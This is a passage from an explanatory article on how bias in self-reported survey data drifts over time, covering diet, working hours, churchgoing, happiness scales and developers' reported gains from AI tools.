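The formula could also cause drift. It assigns practically the same level of physical activity to everyone of the same age, sex, height and weight, in every decade. If Americans became less active, the formula would increasingly overestimate the calories they burned, and the gap would widen even if people described their meals as accurately as before. It also doesn't account for people who are gaining weight, who eat more than they burn. NHANES used different food databases over the years, so the conversion of meals into calories changed too. One internal review of the 2003–2004 data led to about 400 substantive corrections.

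After the third survey, the gap changed less. Between 1999–2000 and 2009–2010 it grew from 285 to 331 kilocalories for men and from 329 to 367 for women. *Obesity—an unexplained epidemic* notes that reported intake fell slightly between 1999 and 2018, while measured obesity kept rising. The food supply didn't grow either, which suggests that intake really didn't increase. The slight fall is less certain, since a 40-kilocalorie increase in the bias could produce a small decline. Archer and colleagues suggest that years of advice to eat less may have led people to underreport what they ate.

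### Working hours and churchgoing

For working hours and churchgoing, the usual benchmark is a *time diary*, in which respondents go through a whole day and list what they did and for how long. They don't have to estimate a total or answer a question about any particular activity, so they have less room to guess or to give answers that make them look respectable.

*The overestimated workweek* (Robinson and Bostrom, 1994) compared diaries with people's estimates of their working week and found systematic differences. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) puts the overestimate at 10% to 15%. The overestimate for housework reached 50%.

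Jacobs (1998), in *Measuring Time at Work*, notes that the share of Americans working more than 50 hours a week had grown since 1970 in the Current Population Survey, and that this finding would be suspect if people exaggerated their hours. Diary studies suggested that the average working week had become at least six hours shorter between 1965 and 1985. Both findings could be true, since long weeks can become more common while the average falls. But if the average week people reported stayed level over those years, their exaggeration must have grown.

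Jacobs defended the estimates with another measure of working time, which correlated well with them. A high correlation shows that people who report longer hours really do work longer, but it can't show whether the average is right, because the correlation would be the same if everyone added five hours. He also argued that much of the discrepancy came from random error. Someone who reports a 70-hour week has often guessed too high, so almost any second measure will give a lower figure. This could explain why people who report very long weeks seem to exaggerate most. But people who report very short weeks should then err in the other direction, so random error alone wouldn't make the overall average too high.

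The bias depends on exactly what the survey asks. Frazis and Stewart's *Is the workweek really overestimated* compares diaries with several questions put to the same people. Respondents overstated the hours they *usually* worked, but when the Current Population Survey asked about the hours they had *actually* worked in the previous week, their answers were right on average. The diaries come from a survey that began in 2003, so the comparison can't settle whether the bias grew between the 1960s and the 1980s. But a series that switched from asking about usual hours to asking about actual hours would show a drop in working hours that never happened.

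Diaries also contain errors. Robinson and three coauthors acknowledge in *Work Hours* (2011) that respondents can embellish or lie, and that people who can't remember what they did may record what they normally do. Someone who has begun to leave work early might still write down the old hours, so diaries could understate a real decline.

The churchgoing series looks the most stable. In Gallup polls since 1950, between 37% and 49% of Americans have said they went to church in the past week, according to Christianity Today's *How Americans Exaggerate Church Attendance Differently* (2014). The figure was 39% in 2013. Presser and Stinson compared answers to direct questions with time-use data and concluded that attendance had fallen over several decades while reported attendance had not. By the 1990s, various checks suggested that reported attendance was about twice the true figure.

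One explanation is that people who are asked whether they went to church last week answer as if they had been asked whether they are churchgoers. Someone who used to go every Sunday and now goes once a month may still say yes. Their answer would change only when they stopped thinking of themselves as a churchgoer, perhaps years after their habits had changed, and until then surveys could miss a long decline in attendance.

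A change in the bias can also exaggerate a trend. Pew Research Center gradually moved most of its polls of Americans from telephone to online, and Pew Research Center (2021) examines whether its newer figures on religion are comparable with the old ones. If people exaggerate their churchgoing partly to impress an interviewer, they will exaggerate less online, and the switch would make religion seem to decline faster than it did.

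### When the gaps held steady

The table shows how the gap between reports and the benchmark changed over time. Reports fell below the benchmark for weight, BMI and calories, and exceeded it for voting, churchgoing and working hours.

| Reports | Benchmark | Dates | Gap | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity, United States | Scale | 1999–2016 | About 3 points (men), 4 (women) | About right |
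| BMI, United States | Scale | 2011–2023 | 0.7 to 0.9 | About right |
| Weight, Canada | Scale | 2005, 2008 | 1.9, 2.2 kg (men); 2.8, 2.7 kg (women) | About right |
| Obesity, Canada | Scale | About a decade, to 2005 | 4 points, then 8 | Too low |
| Obesity, Ireland | Scale | 1998, 2002, 2007 | 4.4, 7.9, 10.0 points | Wrong direction, but small samples |
| BMI, Australia | Scale | 1995, 2007–2008 | 1.2, 0.6 (men); 1.4, 0.7 (women) | Too large |
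| Voting, United States | Official count | 1952, 1996 | 11, 24 points | Decline missing, or right if the count was at fault |
| Calories, United States | Estimated energy needs | 1976–1980, 1988–1994 | 323, 183 kcal (men); 506, 325 kcal (women) | Probably too large |
| Churchgoing, United States | Time diaries | 1960s to 1990s | Widened | Decline probably missing |
| Working hours, United States | Time diaries | 1960s to 1980s | Disputed | Disputed |

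The three steady gaps all come from surveys that asked their questions in much the same way each time. The calorie gap changed suddenly when a new interview method was introduced, and in Ireland and Australia the arrangements for measuring people changed between surveys. An analyst can find out whether the procedure changed without knowing the size of the bias, so a change in procedure is the most useful warning sign in the table.

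The length of time between surveys is a poorer guide to whether the bias has changed. The American obesity gap hardly changed over several decades, while the Canadian gap doubled in about a decade and then held steady for three years. Shiely and colleagues report that the Swiss gap was also steady, and found no convincing explanation for the differences between countries. A steady bias in one country is therefore weak evidence of a steady bias in another, even when the question is the same.

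The socially desirable answer to questions about voting and churchgoing stayed the same, but on at least one reading of the evidence, fewer people could give it truthfully. If so, constant pressure to give that answer would produce an error that changed over time, as with the intimidating vaccine interviewer.

The firmest results in the table come from checking self-reported weight against a scale, because the accuracy of scales hardly changes from one decade to the next. The longest disputes concern series with a weaker benchmark. When the gap between self-reports and such a benchmark widens, it takes further evidence, such as voter files or food supply figures, to work out which of the two became less accurate.

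## Changes in how people use a rating scale

Many surveys ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, things like how satisfied they are with their lives or how good they are at their jobs. Researchers can't check these ratings against a benchmark, as they can check a reported weight against a bathroom scale. Respondents must decide for themselves what a 6 means, and may decide differently the next time. Their ratings can therefore change when what they are rating hasn't, or stay the same when it has changed a lot.

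*Response shift* is a change in a person's standards, priorities or understanding of a question between two answers. In the equation report = *a* + *b* × truth, new standards change *a* or *b*, while a new understanding of the question changes the quantity that *truth* stands for.

### Real change, new standards and new meanings

In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied programs for improving organizations, described three kinds of change in self-ratings, called alpha, beta and gamma. Suppose a manager named Dana rates her listening skills 6 out of 10 before a training course and rates them again afterwards.

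If Dana has become a better listener and now gives herself a 7, that is *alpha change*, or real change. *Beta change* is a recalibration of the scale. Dana may listen exactly as well as before but give herself a 4, because the course has shown her what excellent listening looks like and raised her idea of a 10. *Gamma change* is a redefinition of the concept. Dana may have thought that listening meant not interrupting, and now think that it also means drawing out what people are reluctant to say. Her new rating then describes a different skill, so subtracting her earlier 6 from it makes little sense.

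These changes can happen together. If Dana improves by two points but also becomes two points stricter, she will give herself a 6 both times. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* advises researchers to rule out gamma and beta change before they call a difference real. It also argues that they must look at individuals, because earlier methods treated change as happening to a whole group. Looking at individuals matters most when someone wants to know how Dana did. In a trend in an average, people who become stricter can offset people who become more lenient, and only the average shift causes bias drift.

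### Trainees who lowered their starting point

Howard and colleagues came across response shift while evaluating an Air Force communication course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it. In interviews, they explained that the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes this study and the four that followed it, all of which Howard and colleagues published in 1979.

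In the second study, Howard and colleagues ran the course again with two groups. One group rated themselves before and after the course, and on average their ratings did not change. The other group gave both ratings after the course, one for how they were now and one for how they had been before, and 71% of them reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' ratings of their present selves did not differ significantly, so the difference in reported change came mainly from how they rated their earlier selves.

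In a *then-test*, or *retrospective pretest*, people rate their earlier state afterwards, so that they judge both states by the same standards. If Dana now rates her old self a 4 and her present self a 6, the difference of 2 is free of beta change.

Dogmatism is hard to observe, so Howard and colleagues turned to skills that other people could judge. They randomly assigned women to a control group or to training that included assertiveness, and analyzed how the women responded aloud to eight recorded situations before and after. The trained women's then-ratings differed from their original ratings, but the control group's did not. Training had a significant effect in 4 of 12 analyses when ratings from before and after were compared, and in 8 of 12 when the then-test was used. Changes measured by the then-test also agreed better with changes in the women's spoken responses. A fourth study,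 with more measures of assertiveness, gave similar results.

The last study followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills, such as those a counselor needs. Each student interviewed a volunteer client for half an hour before the course and again after it, and judges who rated the interviews saw an improvement. The students also reported an improvement when they took the then-test, but their self-ratings from before and after the course showed no overall effect.

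This is good evidence that an ordinary comparison can miss real progress. It is weaker evidence that the then-test measures the amount of progress accurately, because points awarded by a judge and points on a self-rating are different units. The agreement with the recorded responses doesn't show that the amount is accurate either, because, like the correlation Jacobs found for working hours, it would be just as strong if everyone exaggerated equally.

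Howard and colleagues also checked whether the students had simply forgotten their first answers by asking them to recall their original ratings. The average recalled rating was almost identical to the original average, while the then-ratings differed significantly from both. The students therefore remembered how they had rated themselves but no longer agreed with those ratings.

### Memories that fit expectations

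The psychologists Conway and Ross took a less favorable view of such memories in 1984. They randomly assigned students who wanted to improve their study skills to a course or a waiting list. Afterwards, those who took the course recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time, while those on the waiting list showed no consistent error. The course had not improved grades. Conway and Ross argued that people expect a course to help, and that those who see little improvement can still find some by remembering their earlier skills as worse than they were.

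In both cases, people thought less of their former selves after taking a course. Howard's students could still repeat their old ratings, so higher standards are a natural explanation. But Conway and Ross asked students to recall their original ratings, and higher standards don't explain why they got them wrong. A then-test can therefore show progress after a course that taught nothing. Participants may also want to give the organizers good news, a weakness that Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest* lists alongside the method's advantages.

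People misremember their happiness in a similar way. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik used four surveys in which more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Germany had rated their current and past life satisfaction. On average, people understated their past happiness and overstated how much it had improved. Happy people remembered their lives as having gone better than they had, and unhappy people exaggerated how much things had got worse. These errors do not cancel out in large samples. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, French respondents recalled being less happy a year earlier than they had reported at the time, and Americans did the same over five years.

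A trend from repeated surveys and a recalled trend therefore go wrong for different reasons:

repeated trend = real change + effect of changed standards

recalled trend = real change + error in remembering the past

Suppose trainees rate themselves at 6 before a course and 6.5 after it, and then rate their earlier selves at 4.5. The trend is 0.5 using the original first rating and 2 using the recalled one. If their standards rose and they also exaggerate their progress, the first trend is too small, the second is too large, and the real change is somewhere between them. We can only draw this conclusion if we know the direction of both errors. If a course made people more lenient with themselves, both trends could be too large.

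Some evaluators have dropped the original rating and use only the then-test. This saves a survey, but they can't see how much the two trends differ. Nimon and Allen cite researchers who recommend reporting both, and others who interview participants to find out whether and why their standards changed.

The weakness that Conway and Ross found applies to any recalled trend, including the rise from 1.3x to 2x in METR's survey of technical workers. The respondents all knew that AI models had improved over that period.

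### Measurement invariance

Surveys often ask several questions about the same thing, which makes it possible to look for response shift without relying on memory. What researchers hope to find is *measurement invariance*, the property that the same true state produces the same expected answer at every date or in every group. They give each question its own version of the straight line:

answer = intercept + loading × true state + noise

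The *intercept* is the *a* of the earlier equation and the *loading* is the *b*. Suppose a company asks its staff to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they enjoy their work, how fair their pay is and how willingly they would recommend the company. Their answers depend on their overall job satisfaction as follows, with invented figures:

| Question | Intercept | Loading | Average answer if satisfaction is 5 | Average answer if satisfaction is 4 |
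|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Fair pay | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Recommendation | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Statisticians can't observe satisfaction directly, so they infer it from how the answers vary together. They then test three requirements, each stricter than the last.

They begin with *equal structure*, meaning that the same questions belong together at both dates. If staff come to see pay as a separate matter, so that people who enjoy their work are no longer more likely to call their pay fair, the three questions have stopped measuring one thing, which resembles gamma change.

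The next requirement is *equal loadings*, which means that one more point of satisfaction must go with the same difference in answers at both dates, such as half a point on the pay question. If this holds, the company can compare how satisfaction relates to other things, such as whether dissatisfied staff were more likely to resign in one year than in the other, but it still can't compare the averages.

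For that it needs *equal intercepts*. Suppose overall satisfaction stays at 5, but staff learn that a competitor pays more and become stricter about what counts as fair. The intercept of the pay question falls from 2 to 1, and the average answer to it falls from 4.5 to 3.5. The loadings are the same as before, and so is satisfaction, but the average of all three questions drops from 4.83 to 4.5. The reason is that

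change in average answer = change in intercept + loading × change in satisfaction

and only equal intercepts make the first term zero.

In this example the test would reveal the problem, because only the pay answers changed. A real fall in satisfaction from 5 to 4 would have lowered all three answers, by 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 points. But if staff became stricter about everything and their answers fell by the same amounts, no statistical test could tell the difference. Passing the test therefore rules out uneven shifts in standards but not a general one, and a course like Dana's might well raise her standards on every question about listening.

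### Rating other people on the same scale

Another way to detect a general shift is to have respondents rate something that stays fixed. King and colleagues proposed using *anchoring vignettes* in 2004. These are short descriptions of fictional people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes the method as a way to adjust for differences between respondents, but researchers can also use it to compare the same respondent at two dates.

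Suppose a survey on job satisfaction describes Anna, who finds her work dull and has a manager who shouts at her, and Ben, who likes his work but has little chance of promotion. One year, a respondent gives Anna a 3, Ben a 7 and himself a 6. Two years later, he gives Anna a 2, Ben a 5 and himself a 5. His raw satisfaction score has fallen by a point.

The researcher replaces the respondent's rating of himself with his position relative to the vignettes. He scores 1 if he is below Anna, 2 if level with her, 3 if between Anna and Ben, 4 if level with Ben and 5 if above Ben. His score rose from 3 in the first year to 4 in the second, so he has moved from below Ben to level with him, and his raw rating fell because he graded more strictly.

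The rescoring needs two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people grade themselves by the same standards as they grade the vignettes. It fails if they grade themselves more leniently than they grade Ben, for example to impress an interviewer. *Vignette equivalence* means that everybody understands the vignettes in the same way. For comparisons over time, Ben's situation must also mean the same thing at both dates. If promotions have become rare everywhere, having little chance of one may seem like less of a drawback, and respondents may rate Ben higher without having become more lenient.

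The new scores are also coarse, because two vignettes give only five positions. Someone who rates Anna above Ben has no clear position. More vignettes would give finer scores but make the survey longer.

### The dispute over happiness scales

The examples so far have treated ratings as quantities that can be averaged. Averaging requires the steps of the scale to be equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as much of an improvement as going from 7 to 8. If people use the numbers only to rank states, an analyst could just as well use any other numbers in the same order, and the choice can change the result.

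Suppose a survey question about happiness has three possible answers. In the second year, more people answer "very happy", but more also answer "not too happy".

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Second year | 30% | 35% | 35% | 2.05 | 2.23 |

Average happiness rises if the steps between answers are equal, but falls if "pretty happy" is close enough to "very happy" to score more than 2.2. The answers alone don't show which scoring is right.

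In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this affects practically all research that compares average happiness. Their argument concerns the feelings behind each answer as well as the numbers attached to it. People who choose "pretty happy" could be near the top of the range of feelings it covers in one year and near the bottom in the next. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve and estimating the curve's average and variance from the answers.

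But a stretched version of the curve fits the same answers equally well. Suppose the estimated average rises from 0 to 0.1 while the variance falls from 1.2 to 1.0. Replacing each person's happiness *x* with *e*^(2*x*) keeps everyone in the same order but makes differences among the happiest people much larger. For a bell curve, the average of *e*^(2*x*) is *e* raised to the power 2 × average + 2 × variance. That power is 2.4 in the first year and 2.2 in the second, so average happiness falls on the stretched scale. It falls because the happiest people count for more on this scale, and fewer people are extremely happy in the second year. If the variance had grown instead, stretching the bottom of the scale could have reversed the result. Bond and Lang conclude that this approach can rank two groups only if their variances are exactly equal.

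Kaiser and Vendrik's reply, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, gives a simple test of when relabelling can reverse a result. For two years, the test compares the share of people at or below each step of the scale. In the table, the share who are not too happy rises from 20% to 30%, but the share who are at most pretty happy falls from 80% to 65%. Because the shares move in opposite directions, some scoring will reverse the trend. If the second year had been 15%, 60% and 25%, both shares would have fallen, and average happiness would have risen under every scoring.

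Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that reversals usually require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that people don't use it that way. *A Happy Probability* (2024) makes a similar point about the whole debate, which has tended to ask whether ratings are quantities or mere rankings. The essay suggests asking instead how close ratings are to quantities.

People's later behavior gives some evidence about whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations of people in three countries over four decades. The less satisfied people were with their job, partner or neighborhood, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relation was close to a straight line. If a step at the bottom of the scale represented a much larger difference in feeling than a step at the top, one might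 expect a bend. But the straight line doesn't prove that the steps are equal. It would also appear if the chance of leaving rose at an increasing rate with unhappiness and uneven steps offset this.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked people more directly how they spaced the numbers on a scale. In April 2026 they had 1,127 British and American adults rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then position a slider for each number to show how far apart the numbers had seemed. They scored the spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks was 0.17. In another method, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, which showed how much height each step covered.

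Kaiser and Lepinteur describe the departure from equal steps as small. It averaged 0.17, compared with about 0.3 if the sliders had been placed at random. People's spacing was clearly more even than random placement, but they may still bend the scale somewhat. Clumsy slider placement may account for part of the departure.

To find out how much the spacing between points on a scale matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. For about 25% of the results, some plausible spacing would reverse the direction. If any spacing is allowed, the figure rises to about 60%. Each reversal needs a particular spacing, and people may not use the scale that way, so the 25% figure does not mean that a quarter of the results are wrong. Precise estimates were much less likely to reverse. Of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level,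 about 95% remained significant at the 5% level under any spacing.

The effects of unemployment and income rarely changed direction, but the ratio between them, which economists use to put a price on unemployment, varied a great deal even with modest bending of the scale. Similarly, a clear rise in average reported satisfaction probably means that satisfaction rose, but saying it rose twice as much as in an earlier rise is justified only if the steps between points on the scale are nearly equal.

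Analysts can avoid the problem by comparing medians, because relabelling doesn't change which answer the middle person gave. But the median of a short scale often doesn't move. In the table, the median answer is "pretty happy" in both years.

### Do standards rise with living conditions?

Even if the steps on a rating scale are unequal, people may use the scale the same way every year. Whether they do matters for a long-standing puzzle in happiness research. The economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but that average life satisfaction in many countries stays flat over the long run even as incomes grow. Some economists dispute this finding.

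Easterlin's explanation was the *hedonic treadmill*, in which people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they don't actually become more satisfied. The alternative is *rescaling*, in which people do become more satisfied but also grade their lives more strictly. Many surveys describe 10 as "the best possible life for you", and the best possible life was presumably better in 2008 than in 1959.

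Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, estimate what happened if rescaling is the explanation. They let the scale either shift, which changes *a* and raises both ends by the same amount, or stretch, which changes *b* and raises only the top. If the scale shifts up by 2 points, someone whose satisfaction stays at 8 on the old scale will report 6. If it stretches by 10%, they will report 7.3.

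Prati and Senik apply a then-test to a whole country. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, they rated their current lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. The repeated trend is therefore a rise of 0.23, and the recalled trend is a rise of 0.89. Prati and Senik attribute most of the difference to rescaling, but allow for a memory error of 0.12. They estimated this error by interviewing 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that people's standards change little in that time. Adding 0.12 to the recalled rating gives 6.04, so if the scale only shifted, the real rise over the five years was 0.77.

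Linking such comparisons gives a series that runs to 2008. If the scale only shifted, Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled over the half century. If it only stretched, satisfaction grew about two and a half times, to the equivalent of 17.2 on the original 0-to-10 scale.

These totals depend heavily on the memory error being the same for five years as for two weeks. Prati and Senik tested a version of this assumption with 557 people in Britain, who on average recalled their income from two years ago about as accurately as their income from one year ago. But Conway and Ross's students misremembered because they expected improvement, and people expect more improvement over five years than over two weeks. People can also revise their past satisfaction more easily than their past income. Prati and Senik report that satisfaction still rises if the memory error is 0.6, five times their estimate,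 so the direction of their result is more reliable than its size.

The correction doesn't always make the trend more positive. Germans reported higher satisfaction in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in earlier years, but when they looked back in 2022, they rated 2020 as worse than those years. Ukrainians gave their lives about the same rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but after the correction, their satisfaction had fallen by almost two points. It seems much more plausible that Ukrainians lowered their standards than that the war left them as satisfied as before. But people who know that a war has made life worse would also tend to remember the years before it as better than they were.

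Prati and Senik also show that their corrected measure is more closely related to events in people's lives. In a British panel of 990 people, events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained about 3% of the variation in how reported satisfaction changed over a year, compared with 10% or 11% for the corrected measure. Rescaling would produce this difference, but so would the process Easterlin described. He thought that people infer their past satisfaction from what they remember of their circumstances, and if so, their recalled trends would necessarily match those circumstances.

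Prati and Senik acknowledge that the two explanations produce the same data, and no study has conclusively separated them. They think both processes probably play a part and that the true trend lies somewhere between no change and a doubling.

One survey asked 1,627 Americans directly whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in the past five years. It had risen for 42%, fallen for 20% and stayed the same for 38%. Older people were less likely to report a change, so standards may change more slowly in an older population.

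## Novelty, expectations and repeated questioning

People's idea of a good life may take decades to change, but their opinion of a new tool can change within months, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how well the tool works. Early excitement fades, and publicity changes what users expect. In surveys that follow the same people over time, answering a question once can also affect how someone answers it again.

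### Believing that an AI is helping

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectations by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. Medical trials use dummy pills in the same way, and doctors call the benefit of believing in a treatment the *placebo effect*.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. People solved word puzzles either with no support or with what they believed was an AI that adapted to them. Nobody actually had any help, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. Believing in the AI raised people's expectations of their own performance, and the expectations stayed high after they had done the puzzles. They had little reason to change their minds because, like programmers estimating their uplift, they could only compare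 their performance with how they imagined they would have done without the AI.

A skeptical description of the tool may not remove the effect. Kloft and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told participants to expect poor performance from a fake AI system, but the participants still performed better and responded faster. If belief in a tool makes people work better, their reports of working better are partly true, but it would be a mistake to credit the software.

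A more recent experiment found a narrower effect. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) used a computer mouse to test the effects of *AI washing*, the practice of advertising a product as AI when it has little or none. The test relied on Fitts' law, which uses a target's size and distance to predict how long people take to point at it. Participants expected to do better with supposed AI support, but they did no better and didn't rate their performance any higher afterwards. The paper suggests that this may be because people know a mouse so well. It also describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with better ratings in several studies but inconsistent and often absent effects on actual performance.

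Expectations can probably influence self-reports more in programming than in pointing with a mouse. Someone who misses a target sees it at once, but a programmer may not learn for weeks whether a piece of code was good.

None of these experiments measured bias drift, because each compared people with different beliefs rather than the same people at different dates. But if publicity strengthens people's belief in AI each year, the placebo effect could grow and exaggerate the trend. This probably affects forecasts more than reports of past work, since the mouse experiment changed only what people expected. If so, in METR's survey of technical workers, the 2.5x forecast for 2027 would be more vulnerable to hype than the 2x estimate for 2026.

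### When a tool stops being new

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose staff surveys as one way to track how much AI research is done by AI systems. They warn that respondents could overestimate a tool's benefits because it is new, or underestimate them once they are used to it and have recalibrated their standards, expecting more before they call a boost meaningful.

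Users overestimate the uplift at first and underestimate it later, so both errors make their reports fall relative to the truth. Suppose a tool gives a programmer a steady uplift of 1.5x, which they overstate by 0.3 when the tool is new and understate by 0.2 a year later. Their reports will fall from 1.8x to 1.3x. Even if the true uplift rises to 1.8x over that year, their reports will still fall, from 1.8x to 1.6x.

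Chan and colleagues add that people may stop reporting gains on a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. This too would make reported gains lag behind actual gains, with the largest gap where the tools had improved most.

A survey of a whole profession is less vulnerable to fading novelty than a survey that follows individuals, because new users keep arriving. If the mix of new and experienced users stays the same, so does the average bias. The mix can change little even when a technology spreads quickly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large yearly developer survey. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools was 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. If these figures describe the same population, at least 29% of the users in 2024 had started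 within the past year, and at least 22% of those in 2025. The invented biases above differ by 0.5 between new and experienced users, so a drop in the share of new users from 29% to 22% would lower the average report by less than 0.04.

Chan and colleagues suggest novelty and habituation as possibilities but don't measure either. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, followed individuals for long enough to look for these effects. They sent questionnaires in October 2024 and April 2025 to professional software engineers who used AI assistants, and 95 people completed both. In one question, respondents rated how their productivity had changed since they began using an assistant, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better".

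The productivity ratings hardly changed. On both occasions, 84% of respondents reported an improvement. Of those who answered twice, 77% gave the same rating both times, 14% gave a lower one and 9% a higher one. But their average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9.

Flat ratings could mean that the newer tools helped no more than the old ones, or that they helped more but the engineers had come to expect more. The scale is too coarse to distinguish between these explanations, since someone whose gain grew from 20% to 40% might well answer "somewhat better" both times.

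Engineers became less happy with the experience of working. They rated how AI affected the speed and usefulness of the feedback they got, the mental effort of their work, and their ability to concentrate without interruption. The share who said that at least one of these had got worse rose from 14% to 27%. A general loss of enthusiasm should have lowered all the ratings, but the average rating for feedback rose significantly. The averages for effort and concentration fell, though by amounts that chance could explain. This looks more like a change in the work than fading novelty, since engineers also described spending more of their time directing and checking the AI's output.

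The study may also have started too late to measure early excitement, because everyone in it already used an assistant and more than half used one daily. 40% of participants did not complete the second questionnaire. Vella and Blincoe found no significant differences between those who stayed and those who dropped out, but they compared traits such as role and country, not opinions of AI.

### Developers' opinions of AI tools

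Stack Overflow's survey also asks developers how favorable they are toward using AI tools in their work. In 2023, 77% were favorable or very favorable (*Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools*). The share fell to 72% in 2024 (*2024 Developer Survey*) and 60% in 2025 (*Developer Survey 2025*), then rose slightly to 62% in 2026 (*Developer Survey 2026*). The tools improved greatly over those years, so developers' opinions seem to have moved in the wrong direction.

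Stack Overflow suggested in 2024 that disappointing results might explain the first fall. In a later review, it attributed the drop between 2024 and 2025 to novelty "giving way to pragmatic evaluation". Both explanations are plausible, but the published counts suggest a more mundane explanation for most of the 2025 drop.

In 2024, 60,907 people said whether they used AI tools, and 75.6% of them, or about 46,000, did or planned to. The question about favorability has 45,873 answers, so only this group seems to have received it. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,412 answered the one about favorability, so nearly everyone seems to have received both, including the 16% who had no plans to use AI. The share who were *very* unfavorable rose from 1.2% to 9.6%, as one would expect if the 2024 question had left out people who reject AI.

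The size of this effect depends on how many people with no plans to use AI were favorable. If none were, all the favorable answers in 2025 came from the other 84%, of whom about 71% (60 ÷ 0.84) were favorable, almost the same share as in 2024. The same calculation works for the survey's question about trust in the accuracy of AI output, which seems to have gone only to current users in 2024 and to everyone in 2025.

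| | 2024 | 2025, as published | 2025, highest possible share among the kind of people asked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable, all respondents | 72% | 60% | 71% |
| Favorable, professional developers | 72% | 61% | 72% |
| Favorable, people learning to code | 72% | 53% | 66% |
| Trust the output, all respondents | 43% | 33% | 42% |

The last column is an upper limit, because some people who don't use AI may still think well of it. The real figures for 2025 probably lie between the last two columns. Only people learning to code show a clear fall, of at least 6 points, whatever the non-users thought.

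We can also correct the comparison by adding the missing people, those who had no plans to use AI, to the 2024 figure. They made up 24% of respondents that year. If none of them were favorable toward using AI, the share among all respondents in 2024 was 0.756 × 72%, or about 54%, and the 60% in 2025 was a rise. The share fell only if more than about a fifth of them were favorable.

The earlier fall, from 77% to 72%, could have a related cause. Enthusiasts tend to adopt a technology first, so as the share of developers using AI rose from 44% to 62%, the newer users may have been less keen from the start. The average opinion among users would then fall even if nobody changed their mind.

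The change in who answered Stack Overflow's survey is a better reason for caution about the trust question than the one Stack Overflow gives, which is that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral answer. The 2024 results already include a neutral answer, "neither trust nor distrust", which 27% of people chose.

The 2026 figures are hard to compare with any earlier ones because the answer "favorable" became "somewhat favorable". The new wording is weaker, so some people who would once have chosen "favorable" may now choose "very favorable". The share choosing "very favorable" rose from 23% to 32%, while the share giving the milder answer fell from 37% to 30%. Together, the two shares rose by 2 points, which is more than random sampling error would usually produce with this many answers, but the change of wording could easily account for it.

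We also don't know how many non-users answered the AI questions in 2026. Only 0.5% of those who answered the question about trust chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". Some non-users may have picked another answer, such as not trusting AI for most work tasks. But if few of them received these questions, the 62% should be compared with the 72% from 2024, and opinion has cooled after all.

The new wording makes the comparison of trust between the 2025 and 2026 surveys meaningless. The 2026 survey replaced degrees of trust with statements such as "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which 48% chose. A developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could have chosen that statement in 2026 without changing their mind. Stack Overflow adds up the responses for all the statements that mention some trust and reports "a huge increase", from 31% to 87%.

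Each edition of the survey also samples a different population, as Vella and Blincoe point out. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its website, blog and email list. The number of respondents has fallen from about 90,000 in 2023 to 65,000, 49,000 and then 31,000.

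AI itself may have changed who answers the survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions. If the developers who rely most on AI now visit less, they are less likely to see the survey. They are probably also among those who like AI best, since 71% of daily AI users were favorable in 2026, compared with 62% of all respondents. Losing them would lower the average and make opinion seem to cool.

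### Answering the same questions again

Following the same people avoids most of these problems, but people's first answers may differ from their later ones simply because they come first. Diary researchers have long noticed that reports of bad moods and physical symptoms are highest at the start and then decline. Participants might really be feeling better, or their first answers might be too high.

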